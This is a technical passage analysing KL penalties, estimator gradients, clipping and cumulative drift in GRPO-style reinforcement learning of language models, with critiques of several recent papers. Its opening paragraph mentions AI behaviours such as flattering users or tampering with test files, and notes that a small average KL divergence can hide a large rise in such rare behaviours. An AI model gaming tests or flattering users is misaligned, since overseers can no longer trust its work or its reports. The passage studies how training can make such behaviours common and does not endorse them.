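The same calculation applies to correct answers and to any other property of a response, such as switching language, flattering the user or tampering with a test file. A behaviour with probability 1/1,000 can become certain with a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Over a response of 5,000 tokens, that is about 0.0014 nats per token, which would look negligible on a training log. If the behaviour arises on 1% of prompts, the average over all prompts is 0.07 nats per response. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large change in a rare behaviour. Ruling one out requires measuring the behaviour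 itself on prompts where it could occur.

### Mroueh's recurrence

The optimum above assumes plain 0/1 rewards, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the effect of this scaling when the KL penalty is kept. If the model answers correctly with probability p, then in a large group a correct response has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). GRPO is then a contrastive loss that raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend on p.

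Mroueh then imagines that every round of training finds the exact optimum for the advantages computed from the previous round's model. This is again a tilted reference model, with the advantage in place of the reward. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the success probability follows the recurrence

pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp( 1 / (β · √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + c)) )

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The odds on the right are always those of the reference model, so the gains from successive rounds don't multiply together. Only the strength of the tilt changes.

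With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, the recurrence gives success probabilities of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70 in the first three rounds and settles at about 0.68. With plain rewards, the probability would be 0.40. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most 1/2, so dividing by it at least doubles the exponent. At β = 0.04, the odds of success therefore grow by a factor of at least e⁵⁰ if c is negligible.

Mroueh proves that every fixed point of the recurrence lies above p_ref, for any β, because the exponential is always greater than 1 and every round therefore leaves the odds above those of the reference model. Fixed points need not be unique. The example has another very close to 1, and a round that began above about 0.935 would lead there instead of to 0.68. The sequence may also fail to settle. With β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001, the probability of success jumps to 0.35 in the first round, because the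 standard deviation is tiny when success is rare. It then falls back to 0.0015 in the second, because the standard deviation is now large.

The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that the model can represent any policy. To test it, Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with β = 0.1. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and the distance between measured success and the predicted fixed points shrank before levelling off. This is a weak test of the recurrence, because any method that improved accuracy would have reduced the distance. At β = 0.1, the predicted fixed point is nearly 1 for any question the starting model got right even once in 50 samples. The run also ended far below those fixed points, which suggests that the limits of training and generalisation mattered more than the penalty.

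### The gradient of the penalty as coded

Mroueh's derivation uses the exact KL(π‖π_ref). Programs estimate it from samples, usually with one of three formulas. As before, u is the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the current model's:

- K1 = −ln u
- K2 = ½ · (ln u)²
- K3 = u − ln u − 1

K3 comes from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used K1, while *DeepSeekMath* used K3. K1 and K3 average to KL(π‖π_ref) over the current model's samples, but K2 generally does not.

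Training needs the gradient of this average. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each sample and how often the model produces that sample. Automatic differentiation of a loss includes only the first effect, because it treats the sampled tokens as given. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an estimator with the right average can therefore have the wrong gradient.

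For K1 in the loss, the gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and no restraint at all. For K3, the gradient is (1 − u) · ∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest gives

average over y drawn from π of −(π_ref/π) · ∇log π = −(sum over y of π_ref · ∇log π) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the divergence in the opposite direction. K2 has the wrong average, but its gradient, −ln u · ∇log π, is correct for KL(π‖π_ref).

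Tang and Munos call K3's restraining effect incidental. K3 adds the term u − 1 to K1 only to reduce noise, and multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the average estimate unchanged. However, the gradient in the loss becomes λ · ∇KL(π_ref‖π), so all of the restraint comes from this term.

The two gradients differ most for tokens whose probability has changed a lot. If the current model makes a token 100 times more likely than the reference model does, the correct gradient weights ∇log π by 4.6 and K3 weights it by 0.99. If the token has become 100 times less likely, the weights are −4.6 and −99. K3 therefore corrects only weakly for tokens that have become much more likely, but very strongly on the rare occasions when the model samples a token that has become much less likely.

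For a behaviour that hinges on one choice, the least divergence in each direction shows what this means:

| Change in the behaviour's probability | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | KL(π_ref‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 to 1/2 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1/1,000,000 to 1/2 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1/1,000 to 1 | 6.91 | infinite |
| 1/2 to 1/1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) becomes large if training eliminates something the reference model often does. Making a rare behaviour common adds only a small penalty, which hardly depends on how rare the behaviour was.

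The code applies K3 at each token, so in longer responses it compares next-token distributions in the direction KL(π_ref‖π), but after prefixes that the current model wrote. The divergence KL(π_ref‖π) between whole responses would require prefixes from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting update is not the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over responses. The update also ignores the effect of each token on later ones, so if an early token leads into text where the two models disagree strongly, the penalty on that token doesn't include the later disagreement.

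### The stationary policy of GRPO

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived where training would settle under the penalty as coded. They treat each response as a single choice, ignore clipping and look for a stationary policy, one that GRPO's own update would leave unchanged. It satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the expected advantage of response y under π itself. Correct responses all have the same expected advantage, so they again keep the relative probabilities that they had under the reference model. What changes is how much probability stays on wrong answers.

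For large groups and 0/1 rewards, the condition simplifies to β · (p − p_ref) = √(p(1 − p)). With β = 0.04 and p_ref = 0.2, p is 0.999 for large groups and 0.968 for groups of two. Vojnovic and Yun also give lower bounds on p that hold for any nonzero p_ref: 1/(1 + β²) for large groups and 1 − β for groups of two. The failure rate thus shrinks only in proportion to β² or β, whereas under the intended penalty it shrinks exponentially as β falls. At β = 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, neither version lowers the success rate much.

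These bounds are of little practical use for very hard questions. If the reference model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the formula still predicts a success rate of at least 96%, but a real run would almost certainly never sample a correct response to learn from.

Vojnovic and Yun also observe that normalising the reward is equivalent to reducing the penalty's weight from β to β times the standard deviation. Under their large-group formula, β = 0.04 acts like 0.02 at a success rate of p = 0.5 and like 0.004 at p = 0.99, so the penalty would weaken as the success rate approaches 1. Finite groups limit this weakening. With eight responses, the average weight on the reward never exceeds 2.65, so the effective β never falls below 0.015.

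### The missing importance weight

GRPO multiplies the advantage, but not the KL term, by the ratio ρ to correct for stale samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that, as a result, the update is not the gradient of the objective GRPO is supposed to maximise.

Multiplying K3 by ρ fixes more than the stale samples. At the first step ρ equals 1, so the value of the penalty is unchanged, but ρ has a gradient of its own, ∇log π. The product rule gives

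∇(ρ · K3) = (u − ln u − 1) · ∇log π + (1 − u) · ∇log π = −ln u · ∇log π

which is the correct gradient of the token-level KL(π‖π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun proposed this change, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that the corrected estimator, which it names K3⁺⁺, has both the right average and the right gradient. DeepSeek has since adopted the correction itself. Its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the original K3 as particularly troublesome for tokens that are much less likely under the current model than under the reference, where the weight of −99 arose above. The correction doesn't account for a token's effect on later tokens.

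### Experiments with different estimators

A program can also subtract the KL estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, as RLHF programs traditionally did. The policy gradient then supplies the part of the KL gradient that automatic differentiation misses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

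| Penalty | Average gradient with fresh samples | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | stable |
| K3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | stable |
| K3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) minus the gradient of K3 in the loss | partial or complete collapse |

The gradient helps explain the collapse. K3 is large and positive when the current model gives a token far less probability than the reference does, so subtracting K3 from the reward makes that token even less likely. The penalty then pushes the model further from the reference, as measured by KL(π_ref‖π).

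Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on the science questions (3.7%). Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. But they compared the versions at equal β, not at equal divergence, and a lower β generally improved accuracy with both. K1 in the reward may therefore have done better partly because it restrained the model less. Their Qwen run with K3 in the loss did have the lower KL(π_ref‖π), which is consistent with this explanation, although they say that the KL measurement doesn't explain the difference in performance.

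Tang and Munos compared estimators at equal divergence by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and plotting reward against KL(π‖π_ref). K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the trained model is close to the reference. They also trained the 8-billion model to match a 70-billion one, with the two starting far apart. In that experiment, the correct gradient steadily reduced KL(π‖π_ref), while K3 made little progress. A gradient that also counted each token's effect on later tokens worked even better. The choice of estimator therefore seems to matter mostly when the model is far from its reference, which is also when a penalty is most needed.

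In experiments with asynchronous training, where samples lag several updates behind the model, Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss and K1 in the reward both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, at a β of only 0.005. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, claims that K3 in the loss barely regularises, which is too strong as a general statement given these results.

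### Penalties inside a normalised reward

*What Broke & Why* recommends putting K1 in the reward until software libraries adopt the corrected K3. In GRPO this has the side effect of normalising the penalty along with the reward, because the program subtracts the penalty first. The combined reward for response i is rᵢ − β · Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is ln(π/π_ref) for the whole response. Dividing the combined reward by its standard deviation scales both parts equally, so in a group with both correct and wrong responses, the penalty keeps its weight β relative to the reward.

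If every response in the group is correct, however, only the penalty varies, and the advantage becomes

Aᵢ = −(Lᵢ − mean of L) / (standard deviation of L)

β has cancelled. Such a group would produce no update without a penalty, but now it produces a full-strength one towards the reference model, whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001 (unless β is so small that the constant in the denominator takes over). The same happens when every response is wrong. On questions that are far too easy or far too hard, most groups are of this kind.

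Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. Their main experiments subtracted the average reward of the other responses in the group, and their asynchronous runs on number puzzles used Dr. GRPO. Their results therefore support using K1 in the reward with algorithms that skip that division, but don't show that it works as well in the original GRPO.

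## Bounds on how far a single update can move the model

Without a KL penalty, the GRPO loss does not depend on the starting model, so any limit on how far the model moves has to come from the updates themselves. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that on-policy updates provide such a limit, which they call an implicit "KL leash". Their argument has three parts: a bound on how much one update changes the model's outputs, a bound that converts this into a limit on the change in weights, and a lemma about clipping for runs without a KL penalty (β = 0). All three compare the model just before an update, π, with the model just after it, π⁺.

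### The reward-tilted target

The first bound compares the update with a target. Take a reference distribution q and tilt it towards the reward, as in the solution of the KL-penalised objective:

q̃(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose the update moves the weights to the point where the model fits q̃ as well as it can, which means that KL(q̃‖π⁺) is as small as possible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a small enough update,

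KL(π⁺‖π) ≤ (1 + o(1)) · KL(q̃‖π)

where o(1) is an error that vanishes as the target approaches the current model. The model therefore moves no further than the distance that separated it from the target.

The proof relies on second-order approximations. Let Δ be the change in the weights. The divergence from q̃ is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so the update lowers it by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where the matrix H describes its curvature. The divergence between the new and old models, KL(π⁺‖π), is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. H and F average the same second derivatives, H over responses from q̃ and F over responses from π, so they nearly agree when q̃ and π are close. KL(π⁺‖π) is then about equal to the reduction in the divergence from q̃, and that reduction can't exceed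 the initial divergence, KL(q̃‖π).

This result is sound locally, but how much it restrains the model depends on β. Let q be the current model, with a success probability of 0.2 on some question. The target is 0.0008 nats from q at β = 10, 0.11 nats at β = 1, and 1.61 nats at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Reaching a success probability of 1 requires a move of at least 1.61 nats, so at β = 0.04 the bound allows a single update to raise the probability from 0.2 to 1. The approximations in the proof are also unreliable at that distance.

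At β = 0 the exponent r/β is undefined. As β approaches zero, the target approaches q with its wrong responses removed. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note more generally in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that without KL regularisation the optimum typically lies on the boundary of the space of distributions, where some responses have probability zero. A language model with finite weights gives every response some probability, so it can approach such a target but never reach it, and the proposition's best-fitting update may not exist. Zhu and colleagues use clipping for this case.

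Separating the tilt from the penalty would not make the proposition informative when β = 0. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the GRPO update for stale samples by also tilting the current model, but with a separate parameter τ. If τ replaces β and is large, the target is about p(1 − p)/(2τ²) nats away, or 0.00125 nats at p = 0.5 and τ = 10. However, an ordinary GRPO program with β = 0 has no such τ. One would have to infer it from how far the update moved the model, so the bound would only restate that distance.

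### From outputs to weights

The second bound starts from an update that satisfies KL(π⁺‖π) ≤ K for some small K. Then, approximately,

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change in the weights and μ is the smallest curvature of F in the directions that the update can take. This follows because ½ΔᵀFΔ is about equal to the divergence, and ΔᵀFΔ is at least μ‖Δ‖².

Zhu and colleagues don't estimate μ, and the bound is of little use without it. For K = 0.001 nats, the limit on ‖Δ‖ is 0.045 if μ = 1 and 45 if μ is one millionth. In some directions the curvature is exactly zero. For example, in another experiment they rotate the value and output matrices of an attention layer in matching ways, which changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Plain gradient ascent never moves in such a direction, because the log-probabilities have no slope there, but AdamW can, because it rescales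 the step for each weight separately. The weight changes that Zhu and colleagues measured in trained models are evidence that doesn't depend on this bound.

### The clipping lemma

For runs with β = 0, Zhu and colleagues suppose that clipping keeps the probability ratio of every token in the batch between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, none of which can then be larger in size than −ln(1 − ε). This gives

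KL(π⁺‖π) ≤ T · (−ln(1 − ε))

where T is the average response length. They add that for small steps the bound tightens to the order of ε². In that form, the limit per token is about ½ε². At ε = 0.2 the two versions allow 0.223 and 0.02 nats per token, which over a whole response come to:

| Response length in tokens | First form, nats | Quadratic form, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 1,116 | 100 |
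| 10,000 | 2,231 | 200 |

The main text of *The Path Not Taken* gives the bound as O(ε²) and leaves out response length, which makes the bound look much tighter than it is for reasoning models. Making a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain takes 6.9 nats. At 5,000 tokens, even the quadratic form of the bound allows more than fourteen times that between one round of sampling and the next.

Actual updates probably stay far below these limits, because the worst case requires every token to move to the edge of the band. Most tokens in a response are nearly certain given the text before them, and a token with probability 0.99 can rise by only about 1%. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) plots ratios against the sampling model's confidence, and the ratios of near-certain tokens cluster tightly around 1. This reason to expect modest updates has little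 to do with where the clipping limit is.

Response length also weakens the theory behind clipping. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO, which approximates an earlier method that guarantees an update will improve the policy if it stays within a "trust region" around the sampling policy. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the classical error bounds behind this guarantee grow with the square of response length, so they are too loose to guarantee improvement for long responses. The paper derives tighter bounds, some of which grow only in proportion to length. All of these tighter bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token position, which clipping can't control because it treats each token independently.

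### Clipping does not enforce the ratio

The lemma's premise is doubtful, because clipping removes a token's own gradient once its ratio has passed the limit but doesn't push the ratio back. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the rule as a mask on individual tokens. But all tokens depend on the same weights, so an update driven by the unmasked tokens also changes the probabilities of the masked ones. The view that clipping keeps the ratio within the limit is still common. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), for example, describes clipping as enforcing |ρ − 1| ≤ ε.

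Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that clipping does not keep the likelihood ratio within the clipping limit. If a sample's ratio is already past the limit, and the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that also moves this ratio outwards, any sufficiently small step will push it further out. They found this condition in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. The likelihood ratios exceeded 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the clipping limit was 1.2. The optimiser's momentum can also push ratios further past the limit.

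Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, found a similar failure when they trained a simulated walking robot. With ε = 0.1, the setting that performed best, ratios ranged from 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The range widened as the optimiser made more passes over each batch. They proposed dropping clipping and stopping updates on a batch once the average of |ρ − 1| exceeds a threshold.

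These overshoots may differ in size for language models, because PPO in control tasks typically reuses each batch many times, whereas language-model trainers commonly take one to four steps per batch at very low learning rates. The proof still applies, since it requires only that samples share weights.

Clipping also depends only on the sampled token's probability ratio. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and beyond the first few words of a response, most contexts occur only once in a batch, so the probabilities of all the other tokens in those contexts are not checked. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more options, KL(π‖π⁺) can be infinite while the sampled option's ratio stays within the band, because training can reduce another option's probability to zero.

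*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the mismatch with two changes in a token's probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far beyond the usual limit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, which is inside the band for ε = 0.2. Yet the fall requires a divergence KL(π⁺‖π) of at least 0.43 nats, while the rise requires only 0.04. The fall also exceeds the 0.223 nats per token that the clipping lemma allows. Clipping uses only the sampled token's ratio, so it misses the 20-fold increase in the combined probability of the other tokens, from 0.01 to 0.20.

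A wider band would let the probabilities of rare tokens rise, but it would restrain common ones even less. *BandPO* (2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.8 and a band wide enough to permit a rise of 4.0, although the probability can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1.

### What sets the size of a step

The trainer computes the clipping mask before each gradient step, so the mask can reflect earlier steps on the same batch but can't limit the next one. With one update per batch, clipping therefore has no effect unless there are mismatches between the sampling and training software.

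Zhu and colleagues trained their own models with DAPO and no KL penalty. They split each batch of 256 into four parts and took one gradient step on each. With this kind of split, clipping has no effect on the first step, and on the other three it depends only on how far the earlier steps moved the model. Clipping never takes the fourth step's movement into account, because the next round starts with new samples and ratios of 1.

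The size of a step therefore comes from the learning rate and the gradient. Plain gradient ascent changes the weights by ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, so

KL(π⁺‖π) ≈ ½η² · gᵀFg

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong response, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the right one. When the right response has probability p = 0.5, the REINFORCE gradient is 0.25. With a learning rate of η = 1, one step raises p to 0.56, a KL divergence of 0.008 nats. With η = 10, one step raises p to 0.92, a divergence of 0.42 nats. Both steps are fully on-policy and neither involves clipping, so the learning rate alone makes the second divergence more than fifty times as large.

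AdamW rescales the gradient, so the size of a step depends less on the size of the gradient. A weight typically changes by no more than about the learning rate per step, which was 10⁻⁶ in the runs by Zhu and colleagues. One of their models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for 300 rounds of four steps, so a typical weight could have changed by at most about 0.0012, even if every step had moved it in the same direction. This limits movement in weight space, but supervised fine-tuning with the same optimiser and learning rate would have the same limit, because it doesn't come from the model learning from its own samples.

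### How small steps add up

Zhu and colleagues claim only that each update stays close to the current policy. They cite other work, including *RL's Razor*, for the claim that the final policy is close to the starting one. The objections above are to their proof of the per-step claim. The claim itself may well be true of ordinary runs simply because learning rates are small. But even a reliable limit on each update does not limit how far the model moves in total.

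For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If the total change in the weights is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ and F stays roughly constant, the final divergence is

½(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)ᵀ F (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)

Multiplying this out gives the sum of the individual steps' divergences plus a cross term, ΔᵢᵀFΔⱼ, for every pair of steps. If the directions are random, the cross terms roughly cancel and the total is n times the divergence of one step. If all the steps point the same way, the total is n² times that of one step. A thousand steps of 0.001 nats each then give:

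| Average cosine between pairs of steps, measured with F | Total divergence, nats |
|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 1 (identical directions) | 1,000 |

The total can also be below 1 nat if later steps undo earlier ones. The largest figures illustrate how little a limit of 0.001 nats per step restricts the total, but they aren't predictions, because the quadratic approximation breaks down well before 1,000 nats. Even an average cosine of 0.01 between updates, which would be hard to notice in any single pair, raises the total elevenfold.

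Successive updates should partly align, because their batches estimate the gradient of the same objective, often on the same kinds of questions. Their average directions should stay similar until the model has learnt what they reward. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both weights and outputs change roughly linearly over much of training. The noise in individual updates averages out and leaves a steady drift. If the weights drift at a constant rate in a constant direction, the quadratic approximation implies that doubling the length of a run quadruples the model's KL divergence from its starting point.

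*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) suggests a less regular path. A single direction for each weight matrix, fitted to a whole 500-step run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tracked the actual change in weights well. This is limited evidence that the updates were aligned, because the path of a random walk also concentrates in a few directions when they are fitted afterwards. Extrapolating from a direction fitted to only the first 75 steps gave a predicted change that increasingly diverged from the real one in direction and overshot it in size. Early updates were also noisier than later ones. Real runs seem to lie between a random walk and a straight line, and the table shows how wide that range is.

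Zhu and colleagues support the per-step bound by citing a DAPO run without a KL penalty as evidence that the change in KL is bounded. However, their plot shows token-wise KL over the whole run, and its caption describes the KL as steadily increasing "instead of being unconstrained". A curve that rises without sudden jumps is consistent with small individual steps, but those steps could keep adding up, so the plot does not establish an upper limit on the total. Because these values are per token, the divergence over a long response would be much larger.

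### A bound for low-rank adapters

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the total change over a whole run for training with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. Because r is usually far smaller than the dimensions of W₀, LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

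The theorem bounds KL(π‖π₀) after t steps by μ · e^μ, plus higher-order terms. Here μ is a new quantity, unrelated to the curvature above, that contains a factor of √r and grows with the changes in A and B. A second version replaces μ with

C · (2√r + √d + √k)², where C = η√k · G · t · (1 + η√k · G)ᵗ

Here, d and k are the dimensions of W₀, η is the learning rate, and G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. The bound grows with the rank, the learning rate and the number of steps.

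Rottman and colleagues prove the theorem for a single layer with independent yes/no outputs, trained on labelled examples with plain gradient descent. They list the main differences from real GRPO. A transformer has many layers, which can amplify small changes made early on. It samples each token from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and in practice it is trained with AdamW. Their approximation is also local, so it becomes uninformative once the policy has moved far. They also assume random starting values for both A and B, whereas standard LoRA starts B at zero. They offer the theorem as a qualitative explanation.

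The bound is too large to be useful as a numerical limit. With r = 4, d = k = 2,048, G = 1, and the learning rate and run length that Rottman and colleagues used in their experiments (5 × 10⁻⁶ and 300 steps), the second version of μ is about 650, so the bound exceeds e⁶⁵⁰ nats. Raising the rank to 128 increases μ to about 930. Rottman and colleagues identify the √r in the first version as the key insight, but it appears because they bound the length of a matrix–vector product Mx by √r · ‖M‖ · ‖x‖. The standard inequality ‖Mx‖ ≤ ‖M‖ · ‖x‖ doesn't need that factor, so this step doesn't explain why rank would affect drift, although it may well do so.

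Their experiments are more informative. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) on GSM8K at six ranks from 4 to 128, both with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. Divergence from the starting model increased with rank in all three families and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. This may simply be because higher ranks have more trainable weights, and AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate.

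Removing the penalty changed average accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.2 percentage points across the three models and three benchmarks. The largest change was for Qwen on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen's scores there ranged from 25% to 35% across ranks even with the penalty, so the 2.2-point difference could easily be noise.

They also compared rank-16 adapters with full fine-tuning on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. KL stayed about an order of magnitude lower in the adapter runs than in the full runs, whereas the penalty lowered it only modestly in either case. Full fine-tuning reached a final reward of 3.0 with the penalty, but its reward fell to zero without it. The adapter runs ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty, so their lower KL did not simply reflect less learning.

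The learning rate complicates the comparison with full fine-tuning. Rottman and colleagues describe their hyperparameters as fixed, but adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for full training and tried 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for adapters, though on other models. A shared rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ may have been too high for the full run and low for the adapters, which would explain part of the gap. All runs lasted 300 steps and used one random seed, so they do not show whether the adapters would keep drift low over thousands of steps. The full run collapsed even though it used GRPO's clipped objective on the model's own samples, so the training method does not guarantee stability.

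## Whether training ends at the nearest successful policy

Even a reliable limit on each update would not determine where a long run ends. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a theorem stating that policy gradient without a KL penalty converges to the policy with the least KL(π‖π₀) among all those that always succeed. On-policy training would then favour policies close to π₀, even though the loss does not. However, the theorem describes a sequence of exact projections, and gradient ascent can end at a different policy.

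### The theorem

The proof covers one question with a finite number of possible responses and a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose we sample from a policy π and keep only the correct responses. Their distribution, q, is π with the wrong responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Of all distributions that always succeed, q has the smallest KL divergence from π. This divergence, KL(q‖π), equals −ln p, where p is the probability that a response sampled from π is correct.

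Shenfeld and colleagues then relate q to the policy gradient. The average of ∇log π over q is ∇p/p, as in training on correct samples only. If we hold q fixed while differentiating, this gives

∇p = −p · ∇KL(q‖π)

A small policy-gradient step therefore moves the model towards q. From this they conclude that training is equivalent to alternating between two projections:

- qₜ is the distribution with the least KL(q‖πₜ) among those that always succeed.
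- πₜ₊₁ is the policy with the least KL(qₜ‖π) among those the model can represent.

According to the theorem, this sequence converges to the successful policy nearest to π₀ if four conditions hold. The reward must be binary. The policies must form an exponential family, meaning that log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters apart from a normalising term. The family must contain a policy that always succeeds. Each projection must be exact, or the projection errors must have a finite sum.

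Two of these conditions conflict if read literally. The theorem assumes that the policies give every response some probability, so none of them can always succeed. The theorem therefore has to include policies that the family only approaches in the limit, such as the one a softmax approaches as one score goes to infinity.

Shenfeld and colleagues note that the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence to the nearest policy. They still regard the theorem as a principled explanation of the bias they see in practice. In their experiments, KL(π₀‖π) was the best predictor of forgetting, but if π₀ sometimes fails, it is infinite for every policy that always succeeds, so it can't be used to rank those policies.

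### Gradient ascent with three answers

Take a question with two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The starting model π₀ gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The nearest successful policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is 0.22 nats from π₀ in KL(π‖π₀).

Suppose each answer has its own score θ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These policies form an exponential family and can come as close as we like to any distribution over the three answers. The best fit to q₀ = (0.75, 0.25, 0) is therefore q₀ itself, so an exact projection reaches the nearest successful policy in one round.

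Gradient ascent takes another path. The derivative of p with respect to the score of answer i is πᵢ(rᵢ − p), so with a learning rate of 1 the scores change at these rates:

- A: π_A · (1 − p), initially 0.12
- B: π_B · (1 − p), initially 0.04
- C: −p · (1 − p), initially −0.16

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives the general form of this rule for group-based methods. The expected change in a response's score is proportional to its probability, so A's score rises three times as fast as B's, although both answers are correct. The ratio of A's probability to B's is exp(θ_A − θ_B), so it keeps growing for as long as the model sometimes fails. B even loses probability from the first step, because A gains more than C loses.

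A change of variable from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), vᵢ = exp(−θᵢ), gives the whole path. The product πᵢvᵢ is the same for every answer, so vᵢ changes at a rate that depends only on the answer's reward and on quantities shared by all answers. A and B have the same reward, so v_A and v_B fall at the same rate and their difference stays constant.

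If we set the initial scores to ln π₀, then v_A starts at 1.67 and v_B at 5, a difference of 3.33. Training drives v_A to zero, but v_B never falls below 3.33. The ratio π_A/π_B equals v_B/v_A, so it grows without limit and the policy approaches (1, 0, 0). The sum of the scores is also constant, which determines v_C and the rest of the path:

| Success probability | Probabilities of A and B | Split between A and B | KL(π‖π₀), nats | Least possible KL(π‖π₀), nats |
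|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (start) | 0.600, 0.200 | 75 to 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.717, 0.183 | 80 to 20 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.903, 0.087 | 91 to 9 | 0.267 | 0.181 |
| 0.999 | 0.968, 0.031 | 97 to 3 | 0.399 | 0.217 |
| 1 (limit) | 1, 0 | 100 to 0 | 0.511 | 0.223 |

B disappears much more slowly than C. Towards the end, B's probability is roughly the square root of the failure rate, so the failure rate has to fall a hundredfold for B's probability to fall tenfold. A run that stopped at 99% success would still produce B about one time in eleven.

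The excess divergence is modest in this example but can be much larger when there are more correct answers. Suppose the starting model spreads its 0.8 probability of success over a thousand correct answers, the most likely of which has probability 0.001. The nearest successful policy is still 0.22 nats from the starting model, but gradient ascent would end 6.9 nats away, at the policy that always gives the most likely correct answer.

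Gradient ascent favours answers the model already tends to give. Of the policies that always give the same correct answer, it ends at the one closest to π₀, which is always answering A (0.51 nats away, compared with 1.61 for always answering B). The example therefore doesn't refute the weaker claim that reinforcement learning ends closer to π₀ than supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary correct answers.

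### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that one gradient step on KL(q‖π) minimises it exactly. If training kept the original target q₀, gradient ascent would eventually reach (0.75, 0.25, 0). But on-policy training draws new samples after each update, so the target moves. After one small step, A has slightly more than 75% of the probability on correct answers. The next target gives A that same larger share, and the following step increases it again.

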